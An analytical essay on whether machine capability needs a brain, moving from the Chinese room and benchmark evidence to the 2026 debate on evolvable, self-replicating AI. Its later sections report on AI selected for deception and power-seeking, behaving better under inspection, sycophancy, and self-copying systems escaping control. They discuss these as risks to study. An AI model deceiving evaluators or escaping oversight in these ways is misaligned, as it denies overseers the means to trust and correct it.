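In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes to other shapes, which he passes out. Chinese speakers read these as fluent answers, but Searle understands neither the questions nor the answers. He argued that a computer running a program has nothing he lacks in the room, since it also manipulates symbols by their form alone. He concluded that running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

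The best-known reply is that Searle is one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system but still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised rules might amount to a second mind that understands Chinese although Searle does not, much as one program can run inside another and do things the outer one can't. Others reply that the room could be connected to cameras and arms so that its symbols relate to real objects. Searle thought this would only give him more symbols to manipulate.

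The example also relies on an intuition about a man with a book, but a rulebook good enough for fluent conversation might require billions of steps for each answer. We can't easily be confident about what such a process would lack, and philosophers still disagree about it.

The Chinese room argument does not undermine the premise about capability, because Searle grants at the outset that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Someone who asks the room which of two mushrooms is poisonous will get the right answer, and will be as safe as if a native speaker had given it.

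Searle's argument does not favour copying the brain in a computer either. He considered a machine that simulated every neuron of a Chinese speaker and concluded that it would not understand Chinese, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. Chalmers thinks a system that duplicated a brain's internal computational structure, and not just its outputs, would also duplicate its understanding and consciousness. A brain emulation would then have a mind, but a machine that matched only a person's behaviour might not. Both philosophers think internal workings matter to whether a machine has a mind, and both can accept that a machine without a mind could still be capable.

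### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block, another philosopher, described a machine in 1981 that was meant to show that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Programmers write down every sensible conversation up to some length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types its next line. It would pass any test no longer than the stored conversations, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

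The table would be absurdly large. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, the number of possible strings of 1,000 characters is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

Most of these are gibberish. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which would leave about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts of that length. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

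Block only needed the machine to be conceivable, because his point was about what "intelligence" means. I think he succeeded, and the example is a good reason not to define intelligence as good conversation. The machine is still capable of conversation within the range its table covers, but not even one character beyond it.

These numbers are also why wide-ranging behaviour is good evidence of how a real machine works. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few for a table of conversations. If it gives sensible answers to many different new questions, it must be working out most of those answers. Evolution could not preserve such a table either, because even with a bacterium's copying accuracy, the table would be far longer than the error threshold allows.

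### Behaviour that nobody has tested

A machine can still memorise some answers and work out others, and testers only see a sample. Suppose a robot has welded 1,000 joints without a failure. Its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a robot with that rate would get through 1,000 joints unscathed about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That would mean 3,000 failures in a million joints. This limit assumes that later joints resemble the tested ones. A machine could also behave differently while being tested, as some self-copying programs evolved to do in Cicala and colleagues' experiment.

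This is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide whether to trust a machine. But the testers lack only more information about behaviour, so the problem doesn't show that capability is something other than behaviour. Knowing how the machine works can supply some of that information. An engineer who discovers that a controller uses a lookup table will expect it to fail outside the table. The engineer has to understand the mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't have to be a brain. A brain emulation would have one advantage, since people have long experience of how other people act in unfamiliar situations, and a faithful copy should act the same way.

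The best AI models of late 2026 illustrate the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four with the same logic but different details. The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four questions correctly four times each, and the top five passed an average of 85.8% of groups.

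Gemini 4 Neon's single-try score was 96.8%. If errors were equally likely on every try, it would give sixteen correct answers in a row only 59% of the time. It passed 85.8% of the groups, so its errors must have been concentrated on particular questions. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question. The models answered that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three versions wrong in 11 of 324 tries combined. Someone who had tested only those three would have concluded that the models had the skill.

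Some failures resemble Block's table on a small scale. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise.

These error rates are a poor guide to how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions in each group correctly, even though the researchers had removed any that fewer than three of four people solved. The best models were therefore more accurate on a single try than a typical person, on a test designed to expose models' weaknesses.

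### How long a task can AI complete?

Another way to describe a range of tasks is by how long they take people. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. They also report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

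The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

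Success half the time is also a weak standard for something a system can "reliably" do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses an 80% standard and compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Even if those ratios are somewhat too high, a gap that large means success on tidy test tasks does not fully carry over to messier work.

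Models are also weaker where nobody can check an answer automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

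None of these machines is a copy of a brain, yet they do work that takes skilled people hours or days. This is enough to support the empirical half of the premise for much of programming and mathematics. It leaves open whether some other abilities need a body or a more brain-like mechanism.

### Do some abilities need a brain or a body?

Several philosophers have argued that computers can't do what brains do. Hubert Dreyfus held that human skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules. J. R. Lucas based his argument on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He argued that a person can see the truth of a statement that a given machine cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a similar argument and suggested that brains use quantum processes that no ordinary computer can imitate.

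Chalmers replies that an artificial system does not have to be an ordinary computer. If brains rely on unusual physical processes, engineers could build machines that use the same processes. The objection he takes most seriously is that something non-physical affects the brain and can't be reproduced, but he sees little evidence for it.

Dreyfus's argument has held up better than Lucas's. Hand-written rules were inadequate for skills such as recognising faces, and AI improved greatly when researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from examples. But Gödel's theorem has not prevented machines from doing advanced mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central problem about prime numbers.

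The brain's way of working is more likely to matter for vision. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in seeing, mostly about where things were in a picture or how many there were. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses in current models.

Extra reasoning does little to correct these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of groups it passed fell by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and rule-following but only 3.1 points in vision. People and models also find different things hard. People were most accurate on the visual questions (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical ones (76%), while models were most accurate in mathematics (98%) and least accurate in vision (83%). The two sets of questions weren't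 identical, so only the rankings can be compared, but the reversal is good evidence that models don't work as people do.

Models' failures on visual tests are poor evidence that developers need to copy the brain, because developers have reduced those failures without copying anyone's visual system. The share of visual groups passed rose from 30.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% with Claude Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

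Physical abilities depend on having a suitable body. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walked down a gentle slope with no motor or controller. The shape and weight of its legs controlled its gait, which one might have expected to require a brain. Even a perfect emulation of a walker's brain would be of little use in a body with the wrong legs. This is a reason to design bodies and controllers together, as researchers have done with some evolved robots, and it makes a copied brain look less useful.

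Skilled use of hands is the biggest missing ability for machines that would have to build their own offspring. In 2025 Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots that could tidy unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, though slowly and with mistakes. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while robot hands have usually had far fewer sensors or none. Self-replication needs both reasoning and manual skill, so a machine that can prove theorems but can't reliably plug in a cable has only part of what it needs.

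### How far brain emulation has got

Brain emulation would let people build intelligence without first understanding it. Chalmers sets out the argument that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, slice it thinly, map every neuron and connection, and run a simulation from the map.

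Brain mapping has advanced much further than brain simulation. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but nearly forty years later no simulation reproduced everything the worm does. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and in 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A simplified simulation based on the fly's wiring correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and help start feeding, but it is far from reproducing how a fly flies, courts and learns.

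A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's. A worse difficulty than scale may be that a map of preserved tissue records which neurons connect but doesn't directly record how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change with experience. The worm's case suggests that this missing information matters a lot, since its map has been small enough to simulate for decades.

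Even a perfect emulation of a brain would only be as capable as the person it copied, though it could run faster. At 100 times normal speed, it would do a century of thinking in a year. But Chalmers points out that emulation isn't obviously an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Making an already accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it cleverer. He expects learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people can improve the procedure and run it for longer. If capability required a copied brain, machines would be much less likely to keep getting more capable.

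### The argument that evolution has already done it

Natural evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Chalmers infers that people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success is evidence that the problem isn't extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the other, people could produce intelligence by running evolution itself on fast enough computers. Only the second would support the hope of evolving intelligent machines, and it depends on how much computation that would take.

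Shulman and Bostrom estimate this cost from the number of neurons that evolution had to work with:

- About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. With 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ neurons.
- Allowing ten times as many for all other animals makes 10²⁵.
- Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. Simulating a billion years in one year means running 10⁹ times faster than real time.
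- Simulating one neuron in real time takes from about one operation per second, in a model that lumps neurons together, to about 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one.

Multiplying these gives between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom put the lower end at 10³¹, though it isn't clear why their figure is a thousand times lower. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶, and they concluded that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

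Computers have improved a lot since 2012, but not nearly enough. A million AI chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would together perform 10²¹. They would need ten trillion years to do what a machine performing 10³⁴ operations a second could do in one year.

The estimate is for repeating evolution with all its waste. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, set gradually harder tasks, and test a design in far fewer operations than an animal's brain performs in a lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom think such savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but admit that they have no good way to tell. The project would need little of today's computing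 power if the saving were 25 orders of magnitude, but would be infeasible if it were only 5.

Physical robots would evolve much more slowly than simulated animals. A simulated animal can live its life in a fraction of a second, but a robot has to move and build in real time. Shulman and Bostrom think that physical robots might take millions of years to repeat the important steps of evolution. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If animals averaged one generation a year, they went through a billion generations in a billion years, and robots that reproduced every day would need 2.7 million years to go through as many. It is therefore not realistic to expect robots to evolve intelligence from scratch, however well they copy themselves.

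Artificial evolution could begin with language models, though, which are a much better starting point than a worm. The largest training runs of recent years have used around 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations in total. Repeating evolution would take about 3 × 10⁴¹, even at the low end of 10³⁴ per second for a year. Language models became capable with less than a hundred-trillionth of that computation, partly because they learned from text written by people, who are themselves products of natural evolution. This strongly supports the version of the argument about engineers, but it doesn't show that blind variation and selection could have produced the same capabilities alone.

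### Would we notice if intelligence were a fluke?

Both versions of the argument assume that evolving intelligence was not extraordinarily hard. The fact that it evolved on Earth does not show this, because there are observers only on planets where intelligence evolved. If it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if it happened almost everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

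How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability, which a thought experiment illustrates. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

One answer uses the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Before seeing your room number, you give heads and tails equal chances. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

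The other answer adds the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number then multiplies the odds of heads by 100, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

The assumptions give very different results when applied to evolution. With self-sampling alone, every evolved intelligent being finds that intelligence evolved, whether that is easy or hard, so our own evolution isn't evidence either way. With self-indication, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the alternative, because it would produce that many more observers like us. That factor is suspiciously large, since it would overwhelm almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that self-indication also makes it certain that the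 world contains infinitely many observers like us, if one gives that idea any chance at all. I wouldn't rest the case for evolving machines on self-indication.

Intelligence outside our own line is more useful evidence, because the selection effect cannot explain it. Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved memory and tool use. So did crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago. Evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system therefore doesn't seem to require extraordinary luck.

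Evolving human-level intelligence may still have taken luck that comparing these animals would not reveal. They all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons might have been very hard to evolve. An octopus's kind of intelligence might also be impossible to extend to a human level, as a chess program's is. No other living species has reached a human level, although people may have prevented that by taking over the niche.

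### Hard steps, or slow oxygen?

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared fairly late in the period when Earth can support life. On current estimates, the planet is 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for perhaps another billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it evolves at all. Carter concluded that human-like life is very rare because it depends on one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available.

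Robin Hanson, an economist, compared the problem to picking locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. Some of the locks would normally take a minute or less, others 10 or 100 hours. In the successful attempts, each hard lock takes roughly a quarter of an hour, however hard it is, because anyone who spent much longer on one ran out of time. You therefore can't tell from a success how hard the hard locks were, but you can get some idea of how many there were, because the time left at the end tends to be about as long as the gap between opening one hard lock and the next.

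If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. With seven steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did would be about

(4.5 / 5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.22,

close to the 21% that Hanson calculated. With many more steps, our early finish would be too surprising. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom count this in favour of the evolutionary argument, since it rules out a long series of lucky accidents in the recent evolution of the brain. One very unlikely accident would still fit.

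Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any "hard steps", meaning improbable ones. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Scientists regard these as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first lineage to take a step may have occupied the niche and kept later ones out. It may also have destroyed the conditions it arose in, as when photosynthesis added oxygen to the air. Or the step may have happened several times, and every lineage but one died out without leaving a recognisable trace.

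A small amoeba called *Paulinella* seems to have turned captured bacteria into permanent organs of photosynthesis about 100 million years ago. Biologists long thought that complex cells had done this only once, more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out long before the age of animals, nobody would have recognised the second origin.

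Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late because Earth's surface was not fit for them, or for some of the steps leading to them, until late in its history, rather than because of luck. For example, complex cells and animals may have been unable to evolve until conditions were suitable. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it. If they are right, Carter's reason for thinking intelligence is rare no longer holds.

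The dispute matters less for machines than for the search for aliens. Engineers don't have to wait for oxygen, and a robot with a battery and a computer can skip four of the five candidate steps, which concern the origin of life, photosynthesis, cells and animals. The fifth is human intelligence. Mills and colleagues doubt that it was a single improbable leap, because other animals have nearly all of its ingredients to some degree, and because our ancestors may have driven other species with similar abilities, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction.

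## What follows for AI systems that copy and change themselves

If machines begin to evolve without anyone directing them, software will probably do so before robots, because it is much easier to copy. In 2026 biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disputed how close this was for evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose variants reproduce, pass on their differences and undergo selection.

The dispute centres on *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by the virologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They warned of a new "major transition", a change in what evolves comparable to the origin of complex cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, their main critic, thinks people still breed AI much as they breed dogs.

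Both sides accept most of the argument's premises. Tests have found AI models that can copy themselves, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry*. AI systems also inherit differences, since developers reuse code, data and training methods, and users modify models and share the results. People keep some variants and drop others. Together, these facts satisfy Lewontin's three conditions. Neither side thinks an AI has to work like a brain to be capable or dangerous. They disagree about who does the selecting, what traits it favours, and how close AI is to evolving without people choosing the goals.

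### Would selection make AI selfish?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI over people. Companies and armed forces compete, so they adopt whichever AI agents get the best results. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. Its owner will then run more copies, and rivals will imitate it. Hendrycks expected that after many rounds of this, the most successful agents would be deceptive and power-seeking. They could be selfish without having selfish motives, in the sense that their behaviour would spread their own kind at the expense of others, as a cuckoo's does.

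Animals evolve to help one another mainly through kinship and the exchange of favours, but Hendrycks doubted that either would make advanced AI help people. Under Hamilton's rule, kinship cannot favour an AI helping a person, however much the person benefits, because their relatedness is zero. Exchanging favours works only while people have something the AI needs.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, reply to Hendrycks that dogs are not related to people either, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people chose which dogs would reproduce and often killed those that attacked them. They define domestication as human control of reproduction. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, while AI is fully domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did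 not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution, which can hold even when a breeder does the selecting, but then predicts the selfishness that comes from selection without a breeder. This criticism is correct. Selection favors whatever traits lead to reproduction, and a breeder can make obedience one of them, so selection alone does not imply selfishness.

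Domestication doesn't make AI safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Their more hopeful examples are aviation and nuclear power, which became safer while companies competed, because customers, regulators and courts punished them for accidents. They concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor, which makes its possible failures harder to list, and that its developers do not fully understand how it works. Another difference is that an AI system may behave better when it is being inspected, which an airliner cannot do.

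### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and the most successful variants spread. Tierra is one of their examples of an ecosystem, although a confined one. They think some current research, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, is moving gradually towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the benchmarks that decide which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring. He is right that this is still breeding, since none of those agents could reproduce outside the program that scored them.

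Evolvable AI could adapt much faster than organisms do. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons: an AI can pass on what it has learned, and it can improve its offspring by design, without waiting for a useful mutation.

AI systems can also gain features from each other. If one line of systems acquires a better memory and another a better way of planning, a programmer can immediately combine the two. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) contrasts this with birds and bats, since bats will never acquire birds' wings. Bacteria are more like AI systems in this respect because they often swap genes.

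Boudry and Friederich draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same facts. They argue that the more designers borrow and the larger the changes they make, the less the process resembles Darwinian evolution, in which separate lines change in small steps. The same would apply to AIs that designed their own successors. But a less Darwinian process is not necessarily safer. An AI that plans its successor controls how its own line changes, but it doesn't control which lines survive. Similarly, competition puts many companies out of business even though they plan their products carefully.

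### Danger before human-level intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think evolved AI could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence, although much of the debate about AI risk concerns machines that match or exceed it. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. An AI that copied itself efficiently would also, sooner or later, take electricity and computers that people depend on.

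Rabies shows that an evolved replicator can do great harm without being clever. It is weaker evidence about how soon AI could do so, because the virus evolved in the wild over a very long time. Boudry says the same of the virus that causes COVID-19. A newly escaped AI would not have that history, though its designers might have given it abilities that blind evolution would take ages to find.

Müller and his co-authors also object more directly to the comparison with dogs and cattle. Breeders mostly selected animals for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which did not affect their control over the animals. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become superhuman without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and uses the internet already has abilities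 that would help it evade control, whether or not it is driven to do so.

### When everyone is a breeder

Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and share the result. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors say that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for obedience, but a platform may then favour whatever holds users' attention, and criminals may favour whatever gets past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops with nobody in charge. He thinks breeders with different tastes should produce variety, as they have with dogs, and that this variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

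Selection by many people or companies is still breeding, but it will produce variety only if they want different things. If thousands of companies all want customers to spend more time with a product, they will push it in the same direction. Decentralised breeding is also much harder to stop. A single breeder can quit, but a company that regrets publishing a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

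In July 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published *Evolvable AI*, carried a commentary by Boudry and a reply by Müller and colleagues. Müller and colleagues argued that even breeding could go wrong, because people will inevitably have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and a rare but catastrophic failure might never occur during testing. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have nearly always worked this way, and bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics.

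That history is not very reassuring. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potatoes that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Such potatoes harm the people who eat them, but farmers can stop planting them, whereas an AI model can be running in millions of places before anyone notices a fault too rare to show up in tests.

Müller and colleagues also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention where serious or irreversible damage is possible. Boudry objected that people who invoke the principle tend to ignore the harm caution can cause, such as deaths from air pollution when countries burn fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. But he is open to a narrower version for catastrophes, and he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Boudry and Müller's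 group disagree much more about how soon such agents might evolve than about what to do with them.

### What AI development rewards

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether AI systems could evolve a will to survive. Evolution selects whole organisms, which must survive long enough to reproduce if they are to leave descendants, whereas AI development selects parts and methods. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, and researchers keep the architectures, data and training procedures that give good results. Neither process directly rewards a system for continuing to exist.

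It is also not always clear what would be trying to survive. One AI product may use dozens of models that start up for a task and shut down afterwards. Copies of a system can also pool what they learn, so that the knowledge outlasts any particular copy.

Drexler concludes that AI systems do not acquire a basic drive for self-preservation by default. They can still act as if they had one, because they learn from text written by people, who want to live. He thinks developers can change such learned behaviour more easily than a drive that underlies everything an organism does. He accepts that economic pressure or deliberate design could produce AI that persistently pursues its own goals.

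His own main worry is that selection favours AI that pleases people. Companies selected social media algorithms to hold people's attention, and those algorithms have contributed to addiction and polarisation. An AI system also doesn't need a will to survive if its users want to keep it. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many had protested.

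### A mathematical model of AIs that design AIs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what could happen if AIs designed their successors and people decided how much computing power each line received. Price's equation implies that selection with exact copying never lowers a population's mean fitness, which gives some reason to expect fitness to rise.

Mutation removes this guarantee, even in biology. A design that tolerates mutations can outcompete a fitter but more fragile one, because most of the fragile design's offspring are defective. AIs that redesign their successors could make far larger changes than mutations do.

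Harris represents the possible designs as an infinite tree with one program at its root. Each program can design various successors, which may be very different from it, and no program appears twice. The model uses two quantities:

- Q(n, m) is the probability that program m designs program n, if it designs anything.
- f(m), the fitness of program m, is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its successors.

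If y(m, t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is

y(n, t + 1) = Σ Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m, t),

where Σ means adding up over every program m. People control f but not Q, so the model describes a breeder scenario in which the animals design their own young.

To measure long-term success, Harris starts with one unit of a program n and calculates Z(s), the total size of its line after s generations. The lineage exponent is

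g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

if the limit exists. This is the average factor by which the line grows in each generation, over the long run.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has a size of 3 and B's has a size of 512. B's line takes over even though A did better at first, because long-run growth depends on the descendants' fitness. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to account for this by estimating how productive an agent's descendants will be.

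Programs that design their own successors do not necessarily improve with each generation. If every program designs only one possible successor, and each is a little worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero. Selection cannot prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from. A capable AI could design a worse successor, just as a good programmer can easily write a program that is bad at programming.

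Harris found a condition that does guarantee improvement, which he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only exact copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's mean fitness will approach the highest level the tree allows.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest possible fitness is 2. At least a tenth of the successors of unlocked programs are locked, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 grows faster, and over 100 generations its size relative to the unlocked population increases by a factor of at least 220. The locked copies therefore preserve a good design even if every later design is worse. It would not be enough for each program to have a probability η of producing a successor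 at least as fit as itself, because mean fitness could then rise and fall forever.

Because of the guarantee, almost the whole population eventually consists of locked copies, which design nothing new. Perfect copying also halted evolution in Hintze's populations of language models. In Harris's model, though, a shrinking minority of unlocked programs might still find better designs.

### Why selection can favour deception

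High fitness is only desirable if people reward the right things. In another version of the model, each program has two independent traits, capability and skill at deceiving the people who evaluate it. Fitness is the sum of what they contribute:

f = f_C + f_D.

With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, the contributions of capability and deception both approach their maximum. Suppose those maximums are 10 for capability and 3 for deception. The most capable honest AI then has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceiver has 13. If they start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly, there will be almost 14 deceivers for every honest AI after ten generations.

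This is a serious problem for anyone who finds domestication reassuring, because in the model people control reproduction throughout. Boudry overstates the case when he writes that nothing about a language model's future propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone. Developers use people's ratings to train models, so when flattery earns a better rating than an honest answer, training strengthens the tendency to flatter. Boudry himself says that the pressure to make AI helpful has made it sycophantic.

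The result holds only if deception adds to fitness. If developers usually caught deceptive models and dropped or retrained them, f_D would be negative and selection would favour honesty. Boudry thinks this happens now. But developers can only select against deception they detect, so deception they miss could still spread.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He acknowledges that AIs could still gain by exploiting flaws in the test, though not by fooling people. The programs in Cicala and colleagues' soup evolved to behave differently during tests even though no person was judging them.

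The model also leaves out much that could matter, including AIs communicating, responding to one another or merging their code. High average fitness would not guarantee safety, since a single bad program might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### People and AI as one evolutionary unit

Selection might also act on people and AI together. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could likewise become parts of a single unit that evolves as a whole.

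For this to happen, combinations of people and AI would have to reproduce as units, and their offspring would have to resemble them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions can make them do so before the partners have evolved any way of staying together. He calls this ecological scaffolding.

In an experiment he describes, researchers grew mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the mixtures and took two samples from each to start the next 60, so each mixture reproduced as a unit. The green bacteria grew faster, and when the researchers chose at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, both colours survived, although the bacteria had begun with no means of keeping the mixture even.

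For people, the equivalent might be a society that required everyone to carry an AI device and gave each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If some combinations of person and device led to more surviving children, those combinations would spread, and selection would make people and devices more dependent on each other. Rainey worries that someone could set up such a system for malevolent purposes.

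This could work in principle, but it would be very slow. At 28 years per human generation, 35 rounds of selection would take nearly a thousand years, and AI would be unrecognizable long before then. Selection also needs inherited differences, but at present millions of people use the same few models, and they don't inherit them from their parents. People could become dependent on AI within a few years without any such evolution, which makes Drexler's worry about AI pleasing people more pressing.

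### Controlling reproduction

*Evolvable AI* proposes restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection so that it does not favour deception. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper calls for centralised human control of AI reproduction. It argues that control must be complete because imperfect control selects for systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

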